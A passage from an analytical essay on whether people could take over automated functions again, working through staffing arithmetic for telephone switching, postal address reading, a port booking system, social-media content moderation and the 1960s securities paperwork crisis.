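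People can also keep the power to halt a process. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) describes how the X-29 team stopped extending the range of speeds and altitudes whenever flight data differed unexpectedly from predictions, and resumed only when it understood why. The team could do this between flights, but switching off the controls in the air would have destroyed the aircraft, whereas a crane driver can just stop. A halt is useful only if the process has a safe state to stop in and people can reach it in time. ONR lets operators start a safety system early, but the design should prevent them from cancelling one that is working correctly.

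The remaining option is to change the process so that people have more time. A nuclear plant can store enough cooling water to last until the operators have worked out what is wrong. An aircraft designer can move the centre of gravity forward, accepting extra drag, so that a pilot can fly the plane by hand. How much must be given up depends on what sets the deadline. In securities trading it is largely the speed of rivals, so a change in the rules could relax the deadline for everyone. But the voltage surge in the 2025 Iberian blackout followed from the physics of the grid, and only different equipment or operating limits could have slowed it.

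### Whether setting the rules counts as resuming the function

If a society replaced a complicated AI system with a simple controller that followed fixed rules written by people, it would not be obvious whether people had taken the function back.

If resuming a function means that people do the work themselves, handing it to a simple controller would not count. A machine would still give every response, and nobody could step in if it failed. Writing the controller's rules also gives people less control than it seems to, because they have to foresee the situations in which the rules will apply. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, another unstable aircraft, crashed while landing in 1989. Stein cites media reports that its control hardware had worked properly, and that the control rules had become unstable when they called for the control surfaces to move faster than the surfaces could.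 People had written those rules but could not replace them with better ones at that moment.

But this definition may be too strict for someone who worries about depending on a particular AI system rather than on machines in general. Engineers can write down a fixed rule, test it, predict what it will do in most conditions and change it if they dislike the result. On the X-29, measured responses agreed closely with the predictions. Few people would say that a pilot has lost control of an aircraft because a circuit steadies its nose, or that a householder has lost control of the heating because of a thermostat. If a simple controller can serve the function's purpose, people have recovered the decisions that matter to them, even though they still cannot do the work by hand. It makes sense to record this separately as rule-based fallback, and to claim manual fallback only where people can make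 the responses themselves.

Rule-based fallback closes a volume gap as well as a speed gap, because a fixed rule can screen two million payments as easily as two, but it may not screen them well. A fixed rule is suited to steadying an aircraft because the controller needs only a few measurements and the air does not adapt to the rule. The bank could install a rule that refuses any large payment from an unfamiliar device. It would work in milliseconds, but it would also block honest customers, and thieves would soon learn to make smaller payments. The bank's staff would then have to keep revising the rule. If thieves need a day to get round each new rule and the bank needs a week to write and test the next one, people have a negative time margin even when their only job is to set the rules.

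## Why demand grows after automation and how much of it could be given up

The customs office has a volume gap because parcel declarations grew a hundredfold after automation. Whether such a gap is permanent depends on why the volume grew and how much of it people could do without.

### How cheap work leads to more work

During the nineteenth century, output per hour of labour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses these figures to explain why mechanised industries often hired for decades before they began to shed workers. Each yard of cloth took about a thirtieth of the labour, but people bought a hundred times as many yards, so the total labour needed roughly tripled.

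Bessen's explanation starts from the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that people value different uses of the same thing differently. When stone gets cheaper, builders start using it in place of brick, and towns pave roads with it. Someone who would pay a great deal for a first set of clothes will buy cloth for curtains only if it is cheap. Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price by the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 2%. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, when most people already had about as much cloth as they wanted. For cars it fell from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

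In Bessen's model, the number of workers an industry employs is

L = D(p) ÷ A

where D(p) is the quantity people buy at price p, and A is the output per worker. Better machines raise A, and competition passes the saving on as a lower price. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Manual fallback would need D(p) ÷ A₀ workers, because people using the old method would produce only the old output per worker, A₀, however good the machines had become. That number rises whenever demand grows. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 throughout and the price falls to a hundredth of its old level. Volume then rises tenfold, and the industry employs a tenth of its former workforce but would need ten times its former workforce to go back to the old method. An industry can have too few workers for fallback even when its employment is growing. The cotton industry took on more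 people during the nineteenth century, but making the cloth of 1900 by the methods of 1800 would have taken about a hundred times the labour of 1800.

Bessen sets aside jobs that machines take over completely, because demand then has no effect on how many people the industry employs. But demand matters just as much in those cases to anyone who might want people to take the function back, because it still determines how much work they would have to do.

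Some of the new demand comes from services that were too expensive to offer before automation. If an analyst had to check every card payment, a bus company would sell weekly passes rather than charge for each ride. Once software checks payments for a fraction of a cent, the company can charge by the ride, and a commuter who made one payment a week makes ten.

Machines also create work for one another. A travel website may run a program that checks an airline's fares every minute. The airline's software changes its fares when it detects a rival's change, so every other program has a new fare to look up, even though no passenger has asked for anything. Much of the order and cancellation traffic on securities exchanges arises in a similar way. This work is machine-generated load. It exists only because machines do the function or take part in it, and it would shrink if people withdrew the machines.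 For example, nobody would check fares every minute if the airline quoted them only by telephone.

Adversaries add to the load too. If a spammer wants 1,000 messages to reach readers and the filter lets through one in a hundred, the spammer has to send 100,000. If a better filter lets through one in a thousand, the spammer has to send a million, which costs very little more. The better filter then has ten times as many messages to screen. This load is harder to shed than the fare enquiries, because if an e-mail provider replaced its filter with human screeners, they would face the full million messages unless someone also stopped the senders.

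### Operators and automatic dialling

The telephone exchange is a popular example of a function that outgrew human labour. In a manual exchange, a light on the switchboard came on when someone wanted to make a call. An operator asked for the number and plugged a wire into the right socket. In a large city, the operator usually passed the call to a second operator, who completed the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) cites a 1947 account in which the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times and the second 800 to 1,000. That works out to about 12 to 18 seconds per call for the first operator and about 4 seconds for the second.

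Operators' work became more complicated as the network grew. A network of n subscribers has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have just over a billion. Operators in large cities had more sockets to reach and more exchange names to learn, and more people handled each call.

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, whose Bell companies dominated American telephony, tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it neither cheaper nor better than operators. In 1917 its engineers began recommending the equipment for large cities, where they expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. About 32% of Bell telephones used the dial system by 1930, and 60% did by 1940. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, switched over in 1978.

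The table uses census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross compiled for the whole US telephone industry.

| Year | Calls (millions) | All employees | Women employed | Women per million calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 5,071 | 78,752 | not recorded | not recorded |
| 1917 | 21,846 | 262,629 | 171,119 | 7.83 |
| 1922 | 24,648 | 312,015 | 207,582 | 8.42 |
| 1927 | 31,614 | 375,272 | 243,470 | 7.70 |
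| 1932 | 30,048 | 334,085 | 205,408 | 6.84 |
| 1937 | 33,618 | 333,162 | 203,440 | 6.05 |

The number of calls more than quadrupled in the fifteen years to 1917, before AT&T had a single dial telephone in service. It rose by only 54% over the next twenty years, which included the Depression. Dialling did not make calls cheap the way power looms made cloth cheap. AT&T wanted to slow the rise in its costs, and local newspapers often reported higher telephone charges when a town switched to dialling. In these decades, growth in call volume was more a cause of automation than a result of it.

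Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that after a city switched to dialling, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%. But people still needed operators for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies, and the national total kept rising. The industry had nearly 190,000 operators in 1930. SPARK Museum, a museum of electrical history, gives a figure of more than 342,000 for the Bell companies alone in 1950, but doesn't name a source.

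### Would every woman have had to be an operator?

Popular accounts often claim that manual switching would eventually have needed every woman in America. Drucker (1985), in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, writes that in about 1909 a Bell statistician projected the growth of calls and of the population, which supposedly showed that every American woman aged 17 to 60 would have to work as an operator by 1925 or 1930. Drucker says Bell engineers put the first automatic switchboard into service two years after the projection.

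Drucker names no source for the projection and is wrong about the switchboard. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. It used Strowger's system, which he had offered to Bell without getting a reply, according to a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. By 1910, about 300,000 subscribers had automatic service. The blog post *Automated Telephone Switching* (2013) gives another version, in which AT&T's publicity department predicted a shortage of suitable young women in order to win over customers who resented dialing for themselves.

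An internal AT&T memo from May 1930 contains a documented but narrower version of Drucker's claim. Feigenbaum and Gross quote its writer, W. M. Orbach, as warning that if growth continued, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years. AT&T had been recommending automatic switching for thirteen years by then, so the memo cannot have prompted the decision. A 1917 memo mentioned a shortage of qualified operators, but that is a much weaker claim.

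In 1917, when nearly all switching was manual, the telephone industry employed 7.83 women per million calls by its own figures, including those who were not operators. At that rate, the calls of 1937 would have needed about 263,000 women, less than 1% of the roughly 36 million women aged 17 to 60 in the United States in 1930. Even if staff had to grow with the square of the number of telephones from 1922 onwards, to allow for the network's growing complexity, the industry would have needed about 380,000 women in 1937, or roughly 1%.

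A statistician in 1909 could not have known how growth in telephone calls would slow. Calls had increased by about 17.5% a year between 1902 and 1907, and at that rate they would have reached about 467 billion a year by 1930, some fifteen times the actual number. Even that many calls would have required only about 3.7 million women, a tenth of those aged 17 to 60. To predict a need for every woman in that age group, the statistician would also have had to assume that the work per call would rise steeply, but the number of employees per million calls had fallen from 15.5 to 12.7 between 1902 and 1907.

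Orbach's version is more plausible because AT&T recruited from a much smaller group. Operators made up about 2% of all working women in 1920, but 4% of those who were young, white and born in America. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so maintaining a workforce of 190,000 could mean hiring 76,000 a year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. AT&T made the shortage worse through choices such as hiring no Black operators until after 1940. It could have employed more operators by relaxing its hiring requirements, or by paying more so that fewer left.

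At the 1917 rate, manual switching would have needed 263,000 women in 1937. If SPARK Museum's figure is right, the Bell companies employed more operators than that in 1950. In that case, people could have handled the American telephone network's calls in the 1930s at extra expense, and the network is not evidence that the function had grown too large for them.

### When the volume falls

Demand can stop growing or fall. Its growth slows when people have as much of something as they want, as happened with cloth. Demand can fall in a recession, as when Americans made 5% fewer telephone calls in 1932 than in 1927. People may also replace something with a substitute, as many have done with letters.

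When a US Postal Service machine cannot read the address on an envelope, it sends a picture to a remote encoding centre, where an employee called a keyer works out the address. The service opened its first centre in Salt Lake City in 1994 and had 55 within three years. The centres once employed about 32,000 keyers, according to the letter carriers' union NALC. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports that keyers processed 19 billion images in 1997. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* records that the service began closing centres in 1999 and had shut 50 by 2009. Only the Salt Lake City centre is left. USPS (2024) reports that it has just over 730 employees and receives about 2.3 million images a day, about 4% of the 1997 rate.

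This decline happened because people send fewer handwritten letters and machines have become better at reading handwriting. Only the drop in letters makes it easier for people to take the function back, since staff would have to read the envelopes that machines now read if the machines stopped.

The total volume of US mail has also fallen, from a peak of about 213 billion pieces in 2006 to a little over half that in 2024. The Salt Lake City centre handles about 1.15 million images a year per employee. At that pace, reading every piece of mail would have taken about 185,000 employees in 2006 and 100,000 in 2024. Both figures are probably too high, because keyers see only the difficult addresses and many businesses print barcodes on their mail before posting it. The staff required would still have fallen by almost half in eighteen years without anyone planning it.

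Even so, many messages that people used to post now travel by e-mail or through websites. The load on automated address reading fell partly because other automated functions took it over, and people would go back to posting some of those messages if e-mail failed. Although the volume gap for reading addresses has narrowed, the gap for delivering messages of all kinds has almost certainly widened.

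### Why today's throughput may be the wrong target

The restored-skill test is whether the people who did a job before automation could handle today's volume. A critic could reply that they would need to handle only the essential load, the work the function needs to serve its purpose. Machine-generated work would disappear along with the machines, and people could do without some of the rest. Returning staff could also use the simpler software of ten or twenty years ago instead of pen and paper.

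Suppose a port uses software to give lorries time slots for collecting containers. The software receives 120,000 requests a day, most of them from hauliers' programs that keep rebooking to get a better slot. A clerk would need six minutes for each request and, as in the earlier staffing example, would work six productive hours per shift.

| Type of request | Requests a day | Hours of work | Clerks on duty |
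|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rebooking by hauliers' programs | 84,000 | 8,400 | 1,400 |
| Changes that people make for convenience | 30,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Bookings that keep cargo moving | 6,000 | 600 | 100 |
| Total | 120,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |

If the port can put only 100 trained clerks on duty, its coverage ratio is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 0.05. But if it stops taking requests from programs and refuses changes for convenience, it sheds 95% of the load and needs only 100 clerks. The coverage ratio rises to 1, although the port has not recruited anyone. In general:

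coverage ratio on essential load = coverage ratio on total load ÷ share of the work that remains

Small differences in that share change the result a lot. If the port could shed only 90% of the work, the ratio would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the port shed 95% of the requests but the remaining ones took twelve minutes each, because the ratio depends on the share of working hours shed, not the share of requests. If clerks spent 30 seconds sorting each of the 36,000 requests from people to find the 6,000 essential ones, they would need another 300 hours a day, and the ratio would be 0.67. Even a ratio of exactly 1 would leave no spare staff for busy periods.

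Older software could make up some of the difference. If a basic booking program cut the handling time to 90 seconds, 100 clerks could deal with 24,000 requests a day, and the port would have to shed only 80% of the load. The postal encoding centres show how much people can do with technology from the 1990s. If all 32,000 keyers were at work in 1997, each processed about 590,000 images that year, or one every eight seconds over 1,320 productive hours. Computers delivered the images and assigned the barcodes, and people read the images that the machines could not.

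This kind of fallback works only if someone keeps a copy of the older software that runs on current equipment and accepts current data, and if enough people know how to use it. Old software is also a poor defence against adversaries, because spammers learned long ago how to get past the filters of 2005. If the old program makes most of the decisions itself, this is the rule-based fallback described earlier, with people handling the exceptions.

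The objection is right about machine-generated load. Nobody loses a service when a program stops rebooking the same lorry, so a coverage ratio that includes such requests exaggerates how hard it would be for people to take the function back. The objection is weaker for requests that come from people, because someone has a reason for making each one.

### Who bears the cost of a lower volume

Dupuit's idea seems at first to support the critic. If people add less valuable uses as the price falls, an organisation could drop those uses first and lose relatively little. How little depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is a constant E, greater than 1, and an organisation keeps only the most valuable share k of the volume, it keeps this share of the total value to users:

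k^(1 − 1 ÷ E)

The most valuable 5% of the volume provides about 55% of the value when the elasticity is 1.25, but only about 22% when it is 2. A high elasticity makes volume grow quickly as the price falls, and more of the value comes from the added volume. So where cheap automation has increased demand the most, users would lose the most value by giving up the increase.

This calculation assumes that the organisation can tell which uses are most valuable. Charging the full cost of human handling would remove many low-value requests without anyone having to rank them, but it would also exclude people who need the service and cannot afford it. Rationing by rule also harms some people. When air-traffic authorities restrict flights during a computer failure, they keep the remaining flights safe but leave other passengers on the ground.

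Losing a use can also hurt people more than gaining it first helped them, because they reorganise their lives and businesses around it. A builder who switched to cheap stone can go back to brick only if someone still makes bricks. AT&T had designed its telephones, numbers, directories and billing around operators connecting the calls, and Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this helped to delay automation for decades. Even after the company had worked out how to switch, preparing a single exchange usually took two or three years. Going back to operators after 1978 would have required much of the same work in reverse, and customers had grown used to dialling.

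Changes for convenience at the port may have been truly optional in the software's first year. Ten years later, nearby factories may keep two hours' stock of parts instead of two days', because they can rebook a lorry at short notice. If 12,000 of the 30,000 daily changes have become essential because they now keep assembly lines running, the essential load has grown from 6,000 requests to 18,000. The port needs 300 clerks on duty instead of 100, and its coverage ratio on essential load has fallen from 1 to 0.33, even though it receives no more requests than before. With two years' notice, the factories could pay for bigger storerooms and go back to holding two days' stock. If the software failed overnight, they would run out of parts in about two hours.

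## Content moderation

Content moderation, the screening of posts on social networks, is one of the few automated functions for which companies must publish figures on both the work and the people doing it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to report every six months on what they took down, how accurate their software is and how many moderators they have.

### From upload to appeal

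TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), submitted to California's attorney general, describes the company's moderation process. Before each video appears, software checks its images, sound and text and looks for matches with earlier violations. If the software finds nothing, the video goes live. The software automatically removes clear violations and sends doubtful cases to a moderator. Moderators also review posts that users have reported and some videos that are drawing a lot of views. Anyone who loses a video or an account can appeal to a moderator.

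Facebook works in much the same way. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), it removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 19.3 million of them automatically. Software made 99% of the spam removals, but people still made most of the removals for bullying, where software made 15%, and for violence and incitement, where it made 11%.

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists removals, user notices, error rates and moderation teams among the things platforms must report. It does not list the number of posts that software screened and left alone, though screening those posts is by far the largest part of the work.

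### Deciding on violations

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review, according to the trade site Social Media Today. If each decision took a person 30 seconds, all 112 million would take about 933,000 hours. That would require about 1,400 moderators, each working 660 productive hours in six months, as in the earlier staffing formula. TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU at the time, judging by Social Media Today's report that the number rose by 64 to 3,738 in the next half-year. In that half-year, TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically.

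The count of 112 million includes comments for the first time, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, so it does not show a fourfold rise from the 27.8 million removals that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives for the first half of 2025. It may also leave out much of the moderation work. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. TikTok's report listed 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative, while the database held 169.2 million. The larger number probably also covers measures short of removal. Even that many decisions, at 30 seconds each, would take about 3,270 moderators, still fewer than TikTok had.

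### Finding them

Human moderators would have to know which items to review. If the software stopped, someone would have to search through all the other content to find them.

TikTok's worldwide reports allow an estimate of how much that is. In the third quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos, about 0.7% of uploads, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the fourth quarter, it removed 175.3 million, about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Dividing each number by its percentage gives about 29 billion uploads in the third quarter and 35 billion in the fourth, or 64 billion in six months. At 30 seconds each, they would take 536 million hours of work, enough for about 810,000 moderators. Because TikTok rounds its percentages, the number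 of moderators could be from about 750,000 to 890,000.

TikTok made 27.8 million removals in the EU in early 2025, before the count included comments. Applying the same percentages to that figure gives a rough estimate of 4.0 to 5.6 billion EU uploads in half a year, which would require 50,000 to 70,000 moderators. TikTok's actual EU staff would give a coverage ratio of 0.05 to 0.07.

The 30-second figure is a guess, and reliable timings are scarce. Candie Frazier, a former moderator of TikTok videos, alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that moderators had at most 25 seconds per video and watched several at once. That would put the time spent on each video well below 25 seconds, but she blamed that pace in the suit for harming moderators. A post in dialect, or a video several minutes long, could easily take two minutes.

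| Time per item | Moderators for 112 million EU removals | Moderators for all EU uploads | Moderators for all uploads worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 470 | 17,000–23,000 | 270,000 |
| 30 seconds | 1,400 | 50,000–70,000 | 810,000 |
| 2 minutes | 5,700 | 200,000–280,000 | 3.2 million |

TikTok's EU moderators could have made all the removal decisions themselves if each took 78 seconds or less, but they would not have had time to screen all the uploads, even at ten seconds each.

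In 2024 TikTok had more than 40,000 people working on trust and safety worldwide and was spending more than $2 billion a year on it, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024). Even if all of them had been moderators, the worldwide coverage ratio would have been about 0.05. A workforce of 810,000 would cost $32 billion a year at the $40,000 per employee assumed earlier, or $8 billion if TikTok hired only where staff cost a quarter as much. Money could close some of this volume gap, but TikTok would have to multiply its budget several times to do by hand what the software already does.

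Meta has a larger gap between the volume of content and the number of people available to review it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the content produced on Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Reviewing each hundred billion within the quarter, at 30 seconds an item, would take about 2.5 million moderators. The company's whole safety and security team has around 40,000 people.

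The gap has also been widening. TikTok removed 113 million videos between April and June 2022, about 1% of uploads, and software made 48 million of those removals, according to Sato's *TikTok removed 113 million videos in three months*. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 184 million videos, about 0.5% of uploads, and software made 178 million of those removals, according to IT-Online. Uploads seem to have roughly tripled in under four years, from about 11 billion a quarter to 37 billion. The EU staff shrank from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026.

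### How much the software misses

If moderation software misses many violations, people taking over from it would not have to meet a very high standard. Recall measures the share of all violating posts that a system catches. Platforms now have to report it, but the figures are close to useless. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, which is exactly the share of its removals that were automatic and almost certainly the same statistic mislabeled. YouTube reported 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. Facebook's figure of 52% is believable, and would mean that its software misses about half of all violating posts. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in every platform's filings and advise caution with all of these data.

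Removal counts are also a poor guide to what the remaining moderators do. People made about 6.9 million of TikTok's EU removals in the second half of 2025. Spread over the working hours of 3,670 moderators, that is one removal every 21 minutes. Removing a post doesn't take that long, so moderators must spend most of their time on posts they leave up, appeals and users' reports, none of which appear in the removal count.

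### YouTube with fewer reviewers

When the pandemic kept reviewers out of its offices in March 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without a person checking them first, roughly the reverse of manual fallback. The company chose to remove too much rather than too little. Between April and June it took down more than 11 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter.

YouTube had expected more appeals and assigned extra staff to them. Users appealed about 325,000 removals, roughly double the previous quarter's, and YouTube restored about half of those videos, up from about 25%. By September it was bringing reviewers back.

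The software kept up with the volume, but YouTube's removals became less accurate, and part of the work it had saved at the first stage came back as appeals. Fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, however, so most of the people who wrongly lost a video in those months may never have asked for it back.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta is now making a similar change on purpose. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and more on AI systems built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June these models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some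 types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same percentages, but they refer to review tasks, not to jobs as its headline suggests.

The number of moderators has fallen less than the number of tasks. Meta reported about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in August, a drop of 23%, according to Social Media Today. In November one employee told the Guardian that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams". *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. These losses were probably the result of earlier cuts, since Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May and called off a second round planned for November, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. *Zuckerberg's plan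 to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) attributes the cancellation to AI agents that had underdelivered.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the new systems work. In the company's tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) said that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

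Both accounts could be true, because an average across all posts can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. Facebook's figures for early 2025, before the change, already varied a lot by language. It later restored 5.9% of the posts that software had acted on in Slovenian, 10.7% in English and 24.7% in Maltese. Meta also does not say in its statement which posts it tested or who decided what counted as a mistake. The employees see the cases that go wrong, and their colleagues' jobs are at stake. A breakdown of mistakes by language and type of violation would settle more than either account.

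Meta also says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. That percentage is small mainly because nearly all posts are harmless and nobody would consider removing them, and 0.1% of a hundred billion items is still a hundred million. The share of removals that are wrong would be more informative.

These staff cuts make little difference to manual fallback, because Meta could not have screened everything by hand with either 7,700 or 5,900 people in the EU. The cuts do matter for the work that still needs people, including some that the law requires people to do.

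### Whether human appeals can keep pace

Article 20 of the DSA bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

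People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so a 30% reversal rate on appeal doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. The rate also depends on the rule. When users appealed in the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 55% of the posts it had removed for nudity, but only 12% of those it had removed for hateful conduct.

At five minutes each, 165 million appeals would take 13.75 million hours, or full-time work for about 5,200 people over two years across all the platforms. In the second half of 2025, TikTok, Meta and YouTube together reported about 17,400 moderators for the EU, though YouTube gave no details about its 6,024. So there are enough people to handle appeals at the present rate, even with a generous handling time.

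In practice the platforms may spend much less than five minutes. Facebook and Instagram decided half of all complaints within 0.9 hours, whereas Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to decide notices of illegal content, all of which it reviews by hand. The law requires supervision, and one person could supervise many decisions that software has in effect already made. If platforms interpret the law that way, the appeals process will keep up with any volume, but a human decision will mean little.

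The number of appeals could also rise quickly. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, mostly for what it calls account integrity, and received appeals over only 3.8 million. Software can write an appeal as easily as it can open a fake account. If the people running those accounts appealed every closure, Facebook would need about 13,700 staff to review them at five minutes per appeal, more than twice the number of EU moderators Meta now has. Filters could discard most of these appeals, but that would automate the one stage that the law reserves for people.

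Language limits capacity further, because idle Spanish-speaking moderators cannot clear a backlog in Estonian. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* compared four companies' reports and found very limited moderation capacity in smaller languages.

Staffing figures also don't show whether users are able to appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users can also go to independent settlement bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These bodies are very small compared with the platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe,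 had received nearly 10,000 disputes and decided about 1,500 when it published its first report, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Its eligible cases had risen more than sixfold in nine months.

### Moderating with fewer reviewers

A platform that had to moderate by hand could choose not to screen every upload, so the number of videos it needed to review might be much smaller than 64 billion.

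A platform could act only on what users report. Facebook received about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content in the EU in the first half of 2025. At five minutes each, about 80 people could handle them. Ordinary reports of rule-breaking are far more common, and users would file many more if software no longer removed anything first. Only about one in five of the illegal-content notices led Facebook to remove or restrict something. If the same proportion held for TikTok, users would have to file about 560 million reports for moderators to find all 112 million violations. At 30 seconds a report, reviewing them would take about 7,100 moderators, roughly twice TikTok's EU staff but only about a tenth of the number needed for full screening.

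Reviewing only what users report would reduce the work, but users would see the prohibited material first. TikTok found 99.3% of the videos it removed in early 2026 before anyone had reported them, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*. People also don't report what they came looking for, so groups that trade in illegal images would largely escape moderation.

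Holding each post until a moderator approves it would protect viewers and remove any speed gap, because the platform controls when posts are published. But it would not reduce the number of posts to review. TikTok's EU moderators would need seven to ten years to get through six months of uploads, and the queue would grow the whole time. Delay is practical only where there are few posts or where people will pay to have them checked.

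Limiting reach looks more promising. A platform could let anyone post to their own followers but recommend a video to strangers only after a person had checked it. If TikTok's EU staff did nothing else and spent 30 seconds on each video, they could check about 290 million videos in six months, or 5% to 7% of the estimated uploads. Since a small share of videos usually draws most of the views, that might cover much of what people watch. TikTok already does a little of this when it sends popular videos for a second look. However, unknown creators would find it harder to be discovered, and the rule would not help someone whose classmates are sharing a humiliating video, since thirty viewers are enough to cause harm.

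Simple rules could also do some of this work. Spam made up 46% of Facebook's removals in early 2025, and limiting how often an account may post stops some of it without judging content. Software can catch known images of child abuse by matching uploads against lists of digital fingerprints. Neither method needs a modern AI system, but they would miss new images of abuse and threats in unfamiliar words.

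Volunteers are the one workforce that grows with the number of users. Reddit and Wikipedia rely on them for much of their moderation, and Meta's Community Notes lets users add context to posts. TikTok has more than a billion users. If each gave about five minutes a month, they could spend 30 seconds on every upload. Few would, and a platform would want several opinions on each video, in the right language, from people who were not friends or enemies of whoever posted it. It also could not lawfully show volunteers the worst material. Paid staff would have to review that material, and they would still need a way to find it among billions of other videos.

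## Securities trading

Buying a share involves three jobs that people once did by hand. Someone decides what to trade and at what price, an exchange matches the order with an opposite one, and the firms then settle the trade by exchanging the share for the money. Software now does nearly all the matching and settling and much of the deciding. Deadlines vary widely. American share trades must normally settle by the next business day. A fund manager can think about a purchase for weeks, but a program that quotes prices may have to change them within millionths of a second.

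### The paperwork crisis

Settling trades became too much work for clerks to keep up with long before computers began to trade. In the 1960s, brokerage firms had five business days after a trade to deliver a paper stock certificate to the buyer. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 5 million shares a day in 1965 to 12 million in 1968, according to Markets Media's *Back to the Future*. The SEC Historical Society records that certificates piled up throughout the financial district while clerks worked seven-day weeks and firms hired third shifts.

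In June 1968 the exchanges began closing on Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up. By then about $4.5 billion in stock was awaiting delivery, according to Time's *Wall Street*, and a partner at one brokerage firm told the magazine, "There aren't enough people". The closures did little to reduce the work, since shorter hours help only if people give up some trades instead of postponing them. When the exchange reopened after the first closure, investors traded a record 21.35 million shares in a day. DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* puts the year's volume at 2.93 billion shares, 400 million more than in 1967, even though the market was open for 12% fewer hours.

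*Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), a chronology that the New York Stock Exchange prepared for Congress, reports that the trading floor itself kept working. People there could match 21 million shares in a day, but the people who settled the trades could not reliably handle 12 million. If the whole market had to return to manual work, it could run only as fast as its slowest job.

These figures approximate the most that a human workforce could do, but that limit depended on how the work was done. Backlogs began to grow in 1967, when the exchange was trading about 10 million shares a day. In early 1971 volume passed the levels of 1967 and 1968 without another breakdown. The exchange attributed this to larger orders, better office procedures and its Central Certificate Service, which kept certificates in a vault and recorded changes of ownership in a simple electronic ledger. By mid-1971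 brokers were making more than 75% of eligible deliveries to one another through the service, which did much to close the gap between trading volume and what staff could settle.

Many firms did not survive, only partly because of excess work. They had hired staff and bought computers to handle the surge, and could not cover these costs when trading and share prices fell. The exchange counted 129 member firms that closed, merged or were taken over in 1969 and 1970. BIS's *The US paper crunch, 1967-1970* (2007) cites a much higher estimate of about 160 failures and roughly as many firms taken over or disbanded. Employers who remember such losses may be slow to hire for a surge that could end, so the feasible workforce can be smaller than the number of people available.

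### Comparing 1968 with 2026

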